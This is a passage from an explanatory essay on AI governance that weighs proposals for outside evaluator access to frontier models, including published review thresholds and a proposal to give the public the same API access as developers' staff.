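De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models but wants published thresholds and deadlines. Export rules have long worked this way. They published how strong encryption could be before controls applied, while the government kept its methods of assessing it classified. Similar rules for evaluators could give them access for a fixed period and let officials withdraw it only for a stated reason, such as a security breach. Evaluators would also need the right to publish without the government's approval, except for specific classified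 or dangerous details. Otherwise the public would get reports from nominally independent organisations that couldn't publish awkward findings.

### Giving everyone the same model

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes requiring developers to give the public API access to any model that any of their employees can use, so nobody would have to choose evaluators. This would make it much harder for a company to hide a rapid acceleration in its AI research, and would stop its staff from gaining power through tools that nobody else had.

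Nardo thinks this would be better than the current situation but much harder to achieve than access for selected outsiders. It might attract a broad coalition, since it would benefit almost everyone outside the companies. But developers could start to see safety groups as part of a campaign against them and become less willing to help.

Some businesses and politicians might support wider release for a different reason. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releasing and exporting models threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, it said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

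For researchers who use models as tools, equal access could close most of the gap with insiders, if they could afford it. It would help evaluators less, because the public version would presumably have safeguards, while the developer's own testers could still use one without them. An API also wouldn't provide the internal records needed to check a developer's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that much of this information is legitimately confidential and needs expert interpretation, so public transparency can't replace auditors with deep access.

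Equal access would also give attackers a powerful model as soon as the developer's staff had it, with no head start for defenders. This makes equal access hard to justify for models that are very good at cyberattacks, unless the safeguards are much more reliable than they have been so far. Kokotajlo could reply that secrecy inside a few companies is the greater danger. Someone who agrees might reasonably accept more misuse in exchange for more public scrutiny. The US government, however, has been moving in the opposite direction since June.
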